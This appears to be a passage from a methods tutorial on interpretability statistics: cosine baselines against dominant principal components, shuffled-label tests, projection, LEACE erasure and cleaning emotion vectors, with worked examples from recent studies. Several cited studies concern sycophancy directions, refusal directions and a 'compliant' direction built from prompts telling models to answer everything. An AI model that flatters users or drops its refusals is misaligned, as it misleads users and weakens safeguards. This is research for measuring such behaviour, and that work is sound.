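Because $S v_1 = \lambda_1 v_1$, the covariance between the two scores is $q^\top S v_1 = \lambda_1 k$, the variance of PC1 times the cosine. For the same reason, the scores on $r$ don't covary with those on PC1. If the variance along $r$ is $\mu$, the candidate's scores have a variance of $k^2\lambda_1 + (1-k^2)\mu$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

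$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + (1-k^2)\,\mu/\lambda_1}}$$

With $k = 0.2$ and 100 times as much variance along PC1 as along $r$, the correlation is $0.2/\sqrt{0.04 + 0.0096}$, or 0.90. PC1 therefore accounts for 81% of the variance of the candidate's scores, even though the candidate is 78 degrees away from PC1. The next table gives the correlation for other cases, with a different ratio of the variance along PC1 to the variance along $r$ in each column.

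| Cosine | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The values in the right-hand columns are plausible. If PC1 holds 30% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions and the other components share the rest equally, PC1 has about 1,750 times the variance of any one of them. The remainders of real concept directions tend to lie along components with more than an equal share, which lowers the ratio.

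The formula holds for the text that produced $S$. In practice the investigator should project new text onto both directions and correlate the scores, because PC1 and the candidate both fit accidents of their own samples. It is worth doing this separately for texts with the concept and texts without it. If both scores rise with the concept, they correlate over the mixed set even if they have nothing else in common. (The 0.999 above is the correlation within a class.)

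Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1. A shift of 10 units along style then counts as 1, since it is one standard deviation, and the concept's 4 units count as 4. The cosine of the rescaled shift with PC1 is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or 0.24. For a difference in means $\theta$, the formula is

$$\frac{\theta^\top S^{-1} v_1}{\sqrt{(\theta^\top S^{-1}\theta)\,(v_1^\top S^{-1} v_1)}}$$

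where $S$ is the covariance within the classes. A low value means that, relative to the usual spread, most of the difference between the classes lies outside PC1. It doesn't mean that the candidate's raw scores are free of PC1, as the 0.999 shows.

This formula applies to shifts between averages, not to the weights of a linear probe, which multiply the activation to give a score. If the investigator whitens the activations and adjusts the weights to keep the scores the same, the cosine between two sets of weights equals the correlation between their scores, so it gives no additional information.

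Whitening also needs a lot of data. *Extraction and integration of genetic networks from short-profile omic datasets* (2019), which uses the same measure under the name "Mahalanobis cosine", notes that the covariance estimate is accurate when samples far outnumber dimensions. With a few hundred texts and 4,096 dimensions, $S$ has no inverse. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue makes it invertible, but the result depends on the constant, so a paper should report it.

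### Random directions

The simplest baseline is a direction drawn uniformly from all possible directions. Turn the coordinate system so that PC1 is the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density, which is proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$, and treats three standard deviations as the threshold for significance. In 4,096 dimensions that is a cosine of 0.047.

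Anyone who compares many directions needs a higher threshold. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derive the distribution of the most extreme angles among many random vectors. A hundred random directions form 4,950 pairs, and in 4,096 dimensions the largest absolute cosine among those pairs is typically about 0.06.

A single random vector is a poor substitute for this calculation, because its overlap could by chance be close to zero or far from it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same formula to directions in a model's parameters and calls the baseline "a distribution rather than a point".

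### Directions from shuffled labels

No extraction method draws its directions uniformly, though. If the labels are meaningless, the difference in means is pure sampling error. With $n$ texts per class, its component along PC1 is $\sqrt{2\lambda_1/n}\;z$, where $z$ is a standard normal number. The squared length of everything else is close to $\frac{2}{n}(\lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d)$, provided that many components share this variance. If PC1 has a share $w$ of the total, the factor $2/n$ cancels and

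$$|\cos| \approx \frac{\sqrt{w}\,|z|}{\sqrt{w z^2 + 1 - w}}$$

Half of all standard normal draws have $|z|$ below 0.674, and 95% have it below 1.96. With $w = 0.3$, the median is therefore $\sqrt{0.136/0.836} \approx 0.40$, and the 95th percentile is $\sqrt{1.152/1.852} \approx 0.79$.

| PC1's share of variance | Median absolute cosine | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024% (equal variance in 4,096 dimensions) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
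| 1% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In a data set where PC1 holds 30% of the variance, a candidate direction whose cosine with PC1 is 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero under the uniform baseline but ordinary under the shuffle baseline. Two directions from independent shuffles also overlap with each other, because each leans towards PC1 or away from it, and their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

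More data doesn't lower these percentiles, because it shortens a direction computed from shuffled labels without changing the distribution of its angles. This is also why a cosine typical of shuffled labels doesn't prove that the overlap is an accident. Suppose PC1 has a variance of 100 and accounts for 30% of the total variance, and each class has 1,000 texts. The candidate direction has a length of 4 and a component of 1.6 along PC1, so its cosine is 0.40, the median for shuffled labels. But the standard error of that component is $\sqrt{200/1000}$, or 0.45, so the classes differ along PC1 by 3.6 standard errors.

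The investigator should compare both the cosine and the raw component $\theta \cdot v_1$ with their values under shuffled labels. The raw component tests whether the classes differ along PC1 by more than chance, while the cosine tests whether the candidate points along PC1 more than a direction computed from shuffled labels would.

### How much a shuffled direction keeps

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three baselines on a real data set. They computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of texts about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then drew 320 directions from each baseline and took the cosine of each with the difference-in-means direction, rather than with PC1.

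| Baseline | Standard deviation of cosine | 5th to 95th percentile | Share at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.014 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | −0.55 to 0.57 | 7.8% |
| Each pair's labels swapped or kept at random | 0.577 | −0.87 to 0.88 | 25.3% |

The standard deviation in the middle row also indicates how much of the candidate lies within the top eight components. If the candidate lay entirely within them, the standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354. The measured 0.338 implies that roughly 90% of the candidate's squared length lies there.

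For the last row, Luo and colleagues derive an approximation. Let $d_i$ be the difference within pair $i$ and $u$ the unit vector along the average difference. Then

$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the square root of the average square. The number of pairs cancels here too. For this data set $A$ is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. They repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of data set and layer in two related Qwen models, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

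Part of this similarity comes from the concept itself. Each difference is the average difference $\bar d$ plus a deviation. If 70 of 128 pairs keep their labels and 58 swap them, the sum still contains $12\,\bar d$. With equal numbers of each, $\bar d$ cancels and only the deviations remain. For unpaired texts, each shuffled class should get half of the texts originally labeled positive and half of those originally labeled negative. Balanced shuffling better estimates sampling error when the concept is real, while unrestricted shuffling tests whether the labels matter at all. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues balanced the numbers of kept and swapped labels within blocks of 16 pairs.

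They also point out that the randomisation test remains valid even when a shuffled direction is close to the candidate, as long as swapping the labels within a pair would have been equally plausible if the concept made no difference. However, the test can't show that the candidate is special compared with unrelated directions.

For a plain difference in means, one could draw random vectors with the covariance of the data instead of shuffling labels. More complicated methods can add biases that such vectors lack. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, then fitted a direction that predicted which option the expert endorsed. In one model, the prediction had an $R^2$ of 0.95, and intervening on the direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched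 geometry. But directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, which the geometry-matched baseline alone would not have revealed.

### The shuffling procedure

Texts that answer the same question or share a template form one prompt family. The investigator

1. groups the texts into prompt families and splits the families into an extraction set and a test set;
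2. computes PC1 from its stated reference set and the candidate from the extraction set, then takes the cosine, the raw component along PC1 and, on the test set, the score correlation;
3. shuffles the labels by family, swapping the two classes throughout a family if it contains both, and otherwise dealing the labels out to whole families;
4. reruns the entire extraction on the shuffled labels, including any filtering, normalisation or choice of layer, and records the same three measures;
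5. repeats steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times;
6. resamples the families with replacement, recomputes the candidate with its true labels, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting cosines as a bootstrap interval.

If the absolute cosine is at least as large as the observed one in $m$ of $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

The bootstrap should also resample the texts used to compute PC1, and the sign of each new PC1 should be chosen to match the original. Taking absolute values instead would push the interval away from zero.

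A test with few families is weak, however many texts each family contains. With five families that each contain both classes, there are 32 ways to swap labels. Swapping the labels in all five families reverses the direction but leaves the absolute cosine unchanged, so there are only 16 different absolute cosines, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/16.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares whole representations and suggests a way to report similarity relative to chance. Its calibrated score is 0 when similarity is at or below a critical value from the shuffles, and 1 when similarity is perfect. If the score rises linearly between those points and the critical value is 0.79, a cosine of 0.85 would give a score of 0.29.

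### When the overlap is small

Researchers also need a baseline to show that two directions are separate. Neuroscientists needed one when they found that motor cortex activity before and during a movement occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* describes how they drew 10,000 random subspaces from the covariance of the recorded neurons and measured how much those subspaces overlapped. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses the same idea for a one-sided test, in which the p-value is the fraction of random subspaces that overlap less than the real ones.

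When PC1 explains 30% of the variance, about 6% of directions computed from shuffled labels have an absolute cosine with PC1 below 0.05. A cosine that small for a candidate direction is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is separate from PC1.

A low cosine may also just mean that one of the directions is noisy. *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits*, another study of the motor cortex, uses the overlap between random halves of a single condition's trials as a ceiling. The equivalent for concept directions is the cosine between candidate directions from two halves of the prompt families. If that cosine is only 0.3, a cosine of 0.1 with another direction is weak evidence that the two directions differ.

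### Refusal and the Assistant Axis

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared a refusal direction with the Assistant Axis in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The refusal direction was the average activation at the last prompt token for 450 harmful requests minus the average for 450 harmless ones. They built their Assistant Axis from role-played responses covering 88 traits. They also extracted a "compliant" direction from prompts that told the model to answer everything or to withhold information. The table gives the cosines at layer 20.

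| Pair | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliant and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and random vector | +0.015 | −0.032 |
| Assistant Axis and random vector | −0.042 | +0.002 |

The random baseline was one seeded vector per model. Zhong and Li describe its cosines as an order of magnitude smaller than the others, but this is not true of every pair. Qwen's refusal cosine of −0.060 is less than twice the size of the random-baseline cosine of −0.032. A clearer baseline is the standard deviation of the cosine between two uniformly random directions, which is 1/√d in d dimensions. Llama has 4,096 dimensions and Qwen 3,584, so their refusal cosines are 7.6 and 3.6 standard deviations from zero, too large for two uniformly random directions.

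It's harder to say whether these cosines are larger than shuffled labels would produce. If the harmful and harmless labels were shuffled repeatedly, the cosine with the fixed Assistant Axis would have a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the axis's share of the variance across those prompts. Llama's −0.118 would fall outside the middle 95% of shuffled cosines only if that share were below about 0.36%, and Qwen's −0.060 only if it were below about 0.09%. The average direction accounts for 0.02% to 0.03% of the variance, but an axis that separates personas could easily account for more.

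The cosines show that these refusal directions are not the same as the Assistant Axis. Only 1.4% of the refusal direction's squared length lies along the axis in Llama, and 0.4% in Qwen. But scores on the two directions could still be correlated. If the axis were a principal component with 100 times the variance of the rest of the refusal direction, the correlations would be −0.77 in Llama and −0.52 in Qwen. The refusal direction also comes from the end of the prompt and the axis from the response, and this difference in token position could itself lower the cosine.

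The results also leave open how refusal relates to PC1 of the trait vectors, whose cosine with the Assistant Axis was about 0.52. Given these figures, the cosine between refusal and that PC1 could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.8.

In Llama, the cosine between refusal and the axis stays between −0.06 and −0.14 at the layers Zhong and Li list from layer 8 onwards. In Qwen it is +0.078 at layer 12, −0.060 at layer 20, −0.089 at layer 26 and +0.007 at layer 28, so its sign depends on the layer. Zhong and Li call the relationship stable across layers, which describes their Llama results better than their Qwen results.

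### The user role and twenty assistant traits

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the user rather than the assistant. They had Qwen 3.5 9B read 720 real dialogues, balanced across 24 types of conversation, and write one paragraph about each from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's. The user-role vector is the difference between the average first-token activations of the two sets of paragraphs. Because both paragraphs in a pair are about the same dialogue, the effect of topic largely cancels out.

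Jeong and colleagues compared this vector at layer 11 with directions for 20 traits typical of an assistant. Most of the cosines were negative, and the strongest of these were for accommodating, rational and cooperative. A few were positive, including those for explicit, deferential, generic and patient. They call the absolute values modest and base their interpretation on the consistent sign.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trait directions aren't independent. If the 20 directions were unrelated, a random vector would have a 1.2% chance of splitting them at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 between negative and positive cosines, in either direction. But suppose each pair of trait directions has a cosine of 0.5 because they all share one assistant-like component. A random vector that points away from this component will then have negative cosines with most of the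 traits. Under this assumption, every count from 0 to 20 negatives is equally likely, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 rises to 48%.

Swapping the user and assistant labels within randomly chosen dialogues would give a suitable baseline. Each shuffle produces a new vector from the same texts, and the investigator can count how many of its cosines with the 20 traits are negative and average all 20. If the real vector's average is far below those of the shuffled vectors, the user role opposes the traits as a group.

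Length, like style, can make two scores rise and fall together. In 3,150 simulated conversations, Jeong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the user-role score and a judge model's rating of how closely the simulated user resembled the real one. The correlation fell to 0.31 after they controlled for response length, so it's worth checking whether a candidate's correlation with PC1 remains after the same correction.

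## Removing the dominant component from a direction

When a candidate overlaps with PC1 by more than shuffled labels would produce, the investigator can subtract the overlapping part and examine what is left. For a candidate $\theta$ and a unit vector $v_1$ along PC1, the remainder is

$$\theta_\perp = \theta - (v_1 \cdot \theta)\,v_1$$

To remove several perpendicular components at once, the investigator puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$ and computes $\theta - UU^\top\theta$.

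In the constructed example, unbalanced styles gave a difference in means of $10u + 4w$, with style as PC1. Subtracting the component along $u$ leaves $4w$, the concept's shift. When we score new texts in which style is balanced, the classes' average scores differ by 16 with either direction, but the standard deviation within a class is 100 with the original direction and 4 with the remainder. A cut-off midway between the averages therefore classifies 53% of the texts correctly with the original and 98% with the remainder.

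The remainder here has 37% of the candidate's length. Rescaling it to length 1 multiplies any sampling error in it by 2.7, so a candidate that lies almost entirely along PC1 can leave a remainder that is mostly noise.

### From the vector or from every activation

"We removed PC1" can mean that the researchers edited the concept vector or that they edited every activation. For a plain score the two give the same number:

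$$\big(\theta - (v_1\cdot\theta)\,v_1\big)\cdot x \;=\; \theta\cdot\big(x - (v_1\cdot x)\,v_1\big)$$

Removing the dominant principal component (PC1) from a concept direction doesn't remove its effect on cosine scores, because PC1 still contributes to the activation's length, which is in the denominator. Suppose an activation has 4 units along the cleaned direction, 3 along PC1, and nothing else. Its cosine with the cleaned direction is 0.8. With 30 units along PC1 instead of 3, the cosine is 0.13, although the concept's part hasn't changed. Anyone who scores with cosines therefore has to remove PC1 from the activations too.

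The bigger difference is that editing a vector changes one measurement and leaves the model alone, while editing the activations as the model runs changes the input to every later layer. The damage can be severe, as when Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's scores in Llama with their average. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) use both operations on two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They subtract a component of neutral text from their emotion vectors, which cannot change the model's answers. In a separate experiment, they delete the emotion directions from the activations of every token in the text, which can change the answers.

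### A right angle doesn't guarantee uncorrelated scores

Because PC1 is an eigenvector of $S$, the remainder's scores are uncorrelated with PC1's over the data used for the PCA. This isn't guaranteed for an axis built as a difference in means, such as the Assistant Axis. Its unit vector $g$ generally isn't an eigenvector of $S$, so a direction orthogonal to $g$ can still have scores that correlate with $g$'s.

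The subtraction can even create a strong correlation. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along $u$ and 1 along $w$, and that $g = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with PC1. If the candidate is $w$, which contains no style, its scores correlate with those on $g$ at only 0.10. Subtracting its component along $g$ leaves $(w - u)/2$. This direction is exactly perpendicular to $g$, but its scores correlate with those on $g$ at −0.98, and style now makes up half of its squared length.

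To get uncorrelated scores from a candidate $v$, one subtracts a different multiple of $g$. Requiring the covariance to vanish gives

$$g^\top S\,(v - c\,g) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{g^\top S v}{g^\top S g}$$

and so the covariance-adjusted direction is

$$v_{\text{adj}} = v - \frac{g^\top S v}{g^\top S g}\;g$$

The coefficient $c$ is the slope from a regression of the candidate's scores on the scores along $g$. The investigator can compute it from two scores per text, without estimating the full covariance matrix. In the example, $c$ is 0.014, so the adjusted direction is almost exactly $w$. Its cosine with $g$ is still 0.70, which does no harm when the direction is used to score texts, although the value looks high. If $g$ is PC1, the formula reduces to the ordinary projection.

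Which version to use depends on the purpose. A detector should use the adjusted direction. For steering, the ordinary projection is the right one, because adding a vector perpendicular to $g$ leaves the score on $g$ unchanged at that layer. An investigator who wants both properties in one vector can project out $g$ and $Sg$ together, at the price of losing more of the candidate. (In the two-coordinate example nothing would remain.)

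The same problem arises when PC1 is computed from a different set of vectors. PC1 of Lu and colleagues' role vectors is an eigenvector of the covariance among roles, which is weak evidence about the covariance among ordinary chat responses. A direction perpendicular to this PC1 may still have scores that correlate with PC1 scores on those responses. So $S$ should come from the kind of text the detector will score.

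The result also depends on whether $S$ includes the difference between the classes. If honest responses really score higher on $g$, a regression over a set containing both classes attributes part of honesty to $g$ and subtracts it. Using the covariance within each class avoids this.

### Erasing a label with LEACE

Sometimes the goal is to remove information about a label, such as whether a response was role-played. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this for the activations as a whole. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate of the activations. Of the many edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

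For a label with two values, write $\delta$ for the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ for the overall average and $S$ for the covariance of all the activations. The formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction estimates how far $x$ lies towards one class, with $S^{-1}$ giving the most weight to coordinates with little noise. The formula then subtracts that multiple of $\delta$.

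Suppose two equally common classes have means that differ by $\delta = (2, 2)$, and within each class the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Deleting the component along $\delta$ makes the means equal, but the mean squared change is 52.5, nearly all of it from variation unrelated to the label. LEACE also makes the means equal, but with a mean squared change of only 4.0. It estimates the class almost entirely from the low-variance second coordinate, so it leaves most of the variation in the first coordinate unchanged.

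The covariance-adjusted direction is a special case. If the "label" is the score $g \cdot x$, then $Sg$ takes the place of $\delta$, and the erased activation is

$$r(x) = x - S g\,\frac{g\cdot(x-\mu)}{g^\top S g}$$

Scoring the edited activations with $v$ gives the same result, up to a constant, as scoring the original activations with $v_{\text{adj}}$. Adjusting the vector is therefore enough to get a single score without the dominant component, but editing the activations is better for training new classifiers on them.

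The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. Naowarat and colleagues therefore split their data in three, fitting the subspace on one part, training the classifier on another and testing on the last. LEACE removed gender and profession from BERT nearly as well as possible, but in the speech model HuBERT some of the erased information was still readable on unseen data.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can remain informative under AUROC even when its average is the same for texts with and without the concept. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it. For example, suppose every text without the concept scores 0, while 90% of texts with it score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.1, so reversing the score's sign gives a detector that ranks 90% of such pairs correctly.

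If most of the dishonest examples are role-played, erasing the role-play label will remove much of the honesty signal too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses a variant called SPLINCE, which erases the unwanted label while keeping the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

### Cleaning emotion vectors with neutral text

All these methods require a choice of what to remove. When the confounds have no labels, researchers can look for them in text that lacks the concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in all. The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted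 the average over all emotions.

Confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores on these emotion vectors. To reduce their influence, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of the top principal components of its activations to explain 50% of the variance, and projected them out of each vector. Neutral text varies in topic, format and style but hardly in emotion, so its main components are likely confounds. Removing the top component of the emotion vectors would be a mistake, because that component separates unpleasant from pleasant emotions.

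According to a footnote in the paper, the cleanup reduced some of the fluctuation in scores from token to token, and the qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. This is reassuring about the findings, but it also makes them poor evidence that the cleanup helps.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats the study on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, with the same design and the same number of stories, newly written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had published the prompt for the neutral transcripts but not the transcripts themselves, so Hollowell used the prompt to generate 500 dialogues between a person and an AI, five for each of the 100 topics, and screened them for emotional content.

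At layer 31 of 46, the cleanup removed 18% of the variance of the raw emotion vectors, whereas even a hundred random directions in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would remove only about 2%. PC1 of the cleaned vectors then accounted for 26.7% of their variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. It had a correlation of 0.72 with human pleasantness ratings over the 45 emotions that had them, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

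Hollowell gives the values of several correlations before and after the cleanup. Two of these correlations concern a baseline built only from Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

| Correlation | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 with pleasantness, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| PC2 with arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
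| PC1 with pleasantness, input embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| PC2 with arousal, input embeddings | 0.282 | 0.179 |
| Vector length with position on PC1, layer 31 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

At layer 31, the cleanup raises agreement with human ratings by 0.04 to 0.05. This is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 45 emotions, since the bootstrap interval for the 0.72 correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. The interval for the difference itself could be much narrower, because both correlations use the same emotions. At the embeddings, the cleanup increases agreement with human ratings on one axis and reduces it on the other. On this evidence, the broad geometry of emotions in Gemma depends very little on the cleanup. A single vector used as a detector could depend on it much more, but correlations over the whole set of emotions don't test this.

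### When the first neutral component holds 99%

Khan and colleagues extracted vectors for eight emotions from small Qwen models, using GoEmotions, a collection of short comments with emotion labels. They computed the neutral components from 12,810 neutral comments in the same collection and used the same 50% cut-off. Cleaning the vectors raised the AUROC for recognising an emotion in new comments, averaged over emotions and layers, from 0.616 to 0.883 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

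Khan and colleagues removed a single component at the layers they chose for their later experiments. It accounted for 99.74% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one, so any cut-off from just above zero to 99% would have given the same vectors. Massive activations are the most likely cause of this dominance, given how large they are in Qwen models. The vectors were computed from averages over all the tokens of a comment, and one enormous activation contributes twice as much to an average of 10 tokens as to an average of 20. The component may therefore mostly reflect the comment's length. Leaving the outlier tokens out of the averages would test this explanation, and might make it unnecessary to remove the component.

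They also subtracted the average vector for four unpleasant emotions from the average for four pleasant ones, and compared the result with a direction for positive versus negative tweets. In the smaller model, the cosine between the two directions was 0.076 with raw emotion vectors and 0.717 with cleaned ones. If the tweet direction is roughly perpendicular to the removed component, this implies that about 99% of the raw emotion direction's squared length lay along that component. Cleaning also improved steering in the larger model. At a strength of 5% of each activation's length, the raw direction moved the model's preference for the label "positive" by 0.28 on a log-probability scale and the cleaned direction moved it by 1.21, compared with 0.59 for the strongest of 50 random directions.

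But the cleanup didn't help classifiers that had all eight emotion scores as input. When these classifiers predicted the sentiment of tweets, their accuracy was 88.7% with the raw scores and 88.0% with the cleaned ones in the smaller model, and 90.7% and 90.1% in the larger one. This makes sense because every raw score contains some multiple of the same unwanted component, and a trained classifier can weight the eight scores so that those multiples cancel. A researcher who reads only one score can't do this, so whether the cleanup is worth doing depends on whether the direction will be used alone.

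### The 50% cut-off and how to sweep it

The choice of 50% has no mathematical basis. Sofroniew and colleagues state the figure without justifying it, and later studies adopted it from them. Hollowell did so to keep the replication faithful. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies it to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with 40 neutral stories. Khan and colleagues list the lack of a full sensitivity analysis among their limitations.

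The same percentage can remove very different numbers of components. In Khan and colleagues' models, it removes one. With forty neutral stories that differed only by noise, it would remove about 18 components. Removing 18 random directions from a vector with thousands of coordinates has almost no effect, good or bad.

The cut-off also refers to the wrong quantity. It measures how much of the variation in neutral text the removed components explain. The investigator wants to know how much of the concept vector is confound, and a confound can be a large part of the vector while being a small part of the neutral variance. Trying a range of values replaces the arbitrary choice with a curve:

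1. Split the labelled texts and the neutral texts by prompt family into parts for fitting, validation and testing.
2. Deal with outlier tokens first, then compute the neutral components and the concept vector on the fitting part.
3. Remove the first $K$ components from the vector for $K$ = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and note what share of its squared length each step takes away.
4. On the validation part, measure the AUROC of the score for the concept, and its correlation with known nuisances such as length, format and topic.
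5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with $K$ directions drawn at random from the covariance of the labelled texts.
6. Choose $K$ on the validation part, then report the test results for that $K$ next to those for $K = 0$.

If the removal works, the correlation with nuisances falls and the AUROC rises or holds steady. At some larger $K$, the AUROC will start to fall because the later components include part of the concept. If the AUROC is flat over a wide range of $K$ before that, a 50% cut-off within that range is as good as any other. If the AUROC is already at its best for $K = 0$ and the nuisance correlations are small, the raw vector is good enough. Studies would be much easier to compare if they reported $K$ as well as the percentage.

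### Removing too much or too little

Neutral text may also vary in the concept. Suppose fear moves activations by 20 units along $w$, and one "neutral" dialogue in ten is frightening. Those dialogues add a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 20^2 = 36$ along $w$ to a noise variance of 1. If style has a variance of 100 along $u$, it accounts for 73% of the neutral variance and fear for 27%. A cut-off of 50% then removes only the style component, while a cut-off of 80% removes both and deletes the fear direction completely.

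Neutral texts are especially likely to vary in the concept when it is a trait of the assistant. It is much harder to find a set of dialogues in which every answer is equally calm, formal or helpful than to find dialogues without grief or terror. To check, the investigator can score the neutral texts with the raw concept vector and read the highest and lowest scorers. If the two groups differ in the concept, the set isn't neutral enough.

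Even with a perfectly neutral set, the cleanup removes part of a concept that genuinely overlaps with a removed direction, as anger may with informality. How much this matters depends on how the cleaned direction is used. Suppose the 10 units along style in $10u + 4w$ belong to the concept this time. The best linear classifier is right 98.0% of the time with both parts of the shift and 97.7% with only the part along $w$, because style is so noisy that the part along it adds little. However, the cleaned direction is a less complete description of how anger changes the activations, since it omits 86% of the shift's squared length. Steering with it may produce anger without its usual informality.

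The opposite failure occurs when a confound varies among the labelled texts but not among the neutral ones. If all the neutral texts in the constructed example had the same style, their activations would not vary along $u$, and the cleanup would leave the unwanted $10u$ in place. Hollowell's emotion vectors come from stories, while the neutral texts are dialogues. Differences between stories, such as first-person and third-person narration, may hardly exist in dialogues, so the dialogues' principal components may not represent them.

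Some confounds did survive the cleanup in Gemma. Hollowell ran the cleaned vectors over 47,274 documents and looked up the single token on which each vector scored highest. For about 52% of the vectors it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word, and the same was true of 66% of random directions. In 36 cases it was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which stands for a person's name in anonymised chat logs. The dialogues that Claude wrote for the neutral set presumably contained no such placeholders, so the cleanup had no way to find them. (The digit could also carry some real information, since earlier work found that models summarise sentiment on names and punctuation.)

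To avoid both failures, the neutral set should resemble the labelled texts in genre, length, topics, source and everything else except the concept. If the vector will score a different kind of text, the neutral set should include that kind too.

Testing cleaned vectors on new texts shows how well they work, but they must be compared with the raw vectors to tell whether the cleanup helped. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a simulated witness for lawyers to practise questioning, and used emotion vectors to compare its testimony with real depositions. They extracted vectors for 23 emotions from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 125 stories per emotion. They then removed the top principal components of the activations on 250 neutral stories, up to the usual 50% of variance. When they ranked the 23 emotions by score on 40 held-out stories per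 emotion, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9.

The average rank of 3.9 after denoising is good evidence that the denoised vectors distinguish emotions in new stories, but it doesn't show how much denoising contributed. The paper describes the result as an improvement from 12, which is the average rank that random guessing would give. It gives no rank for the raw vectors, which might have reached 8, 3.9, or even 3.5. Ranking the same 920 stories with the raw vectors would have shown whether denoising helped, and would have taken almost no extra work.

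## Testing whether the remainder still predicts the concept

When the classes differ in style, a classifier can recognise the concept from style alone. A remainder is therefore useful only if including it improves on the prediction from the dominant-axis score alone, when tested on texts that weren't used to construct the remainder.

### The nested comparison

The investigator fits two logistic regressions. One predicts the concept label from the axis score $a$, and the other also uses the remainder's score $r$:

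$$p_1 = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 a), \qquad p_2 = \sigma(c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 r)$$

The gain is the difference between the two regressions' log losses on held-out prompt families. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the regression gives to the correct label. Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

In the constructed example with unbalanced styles, the candidate is $10u + 4w$. A regression on the style score alone classifies 69% of the texts correctly, with a log loss of 0.58. Adding the remainder's score raises the accuracy to 98.0% and lowers the loss to 0.05. If the concept had no effect along $w$, the remainder would be sampling noise, and adding its score would not improve the regression.

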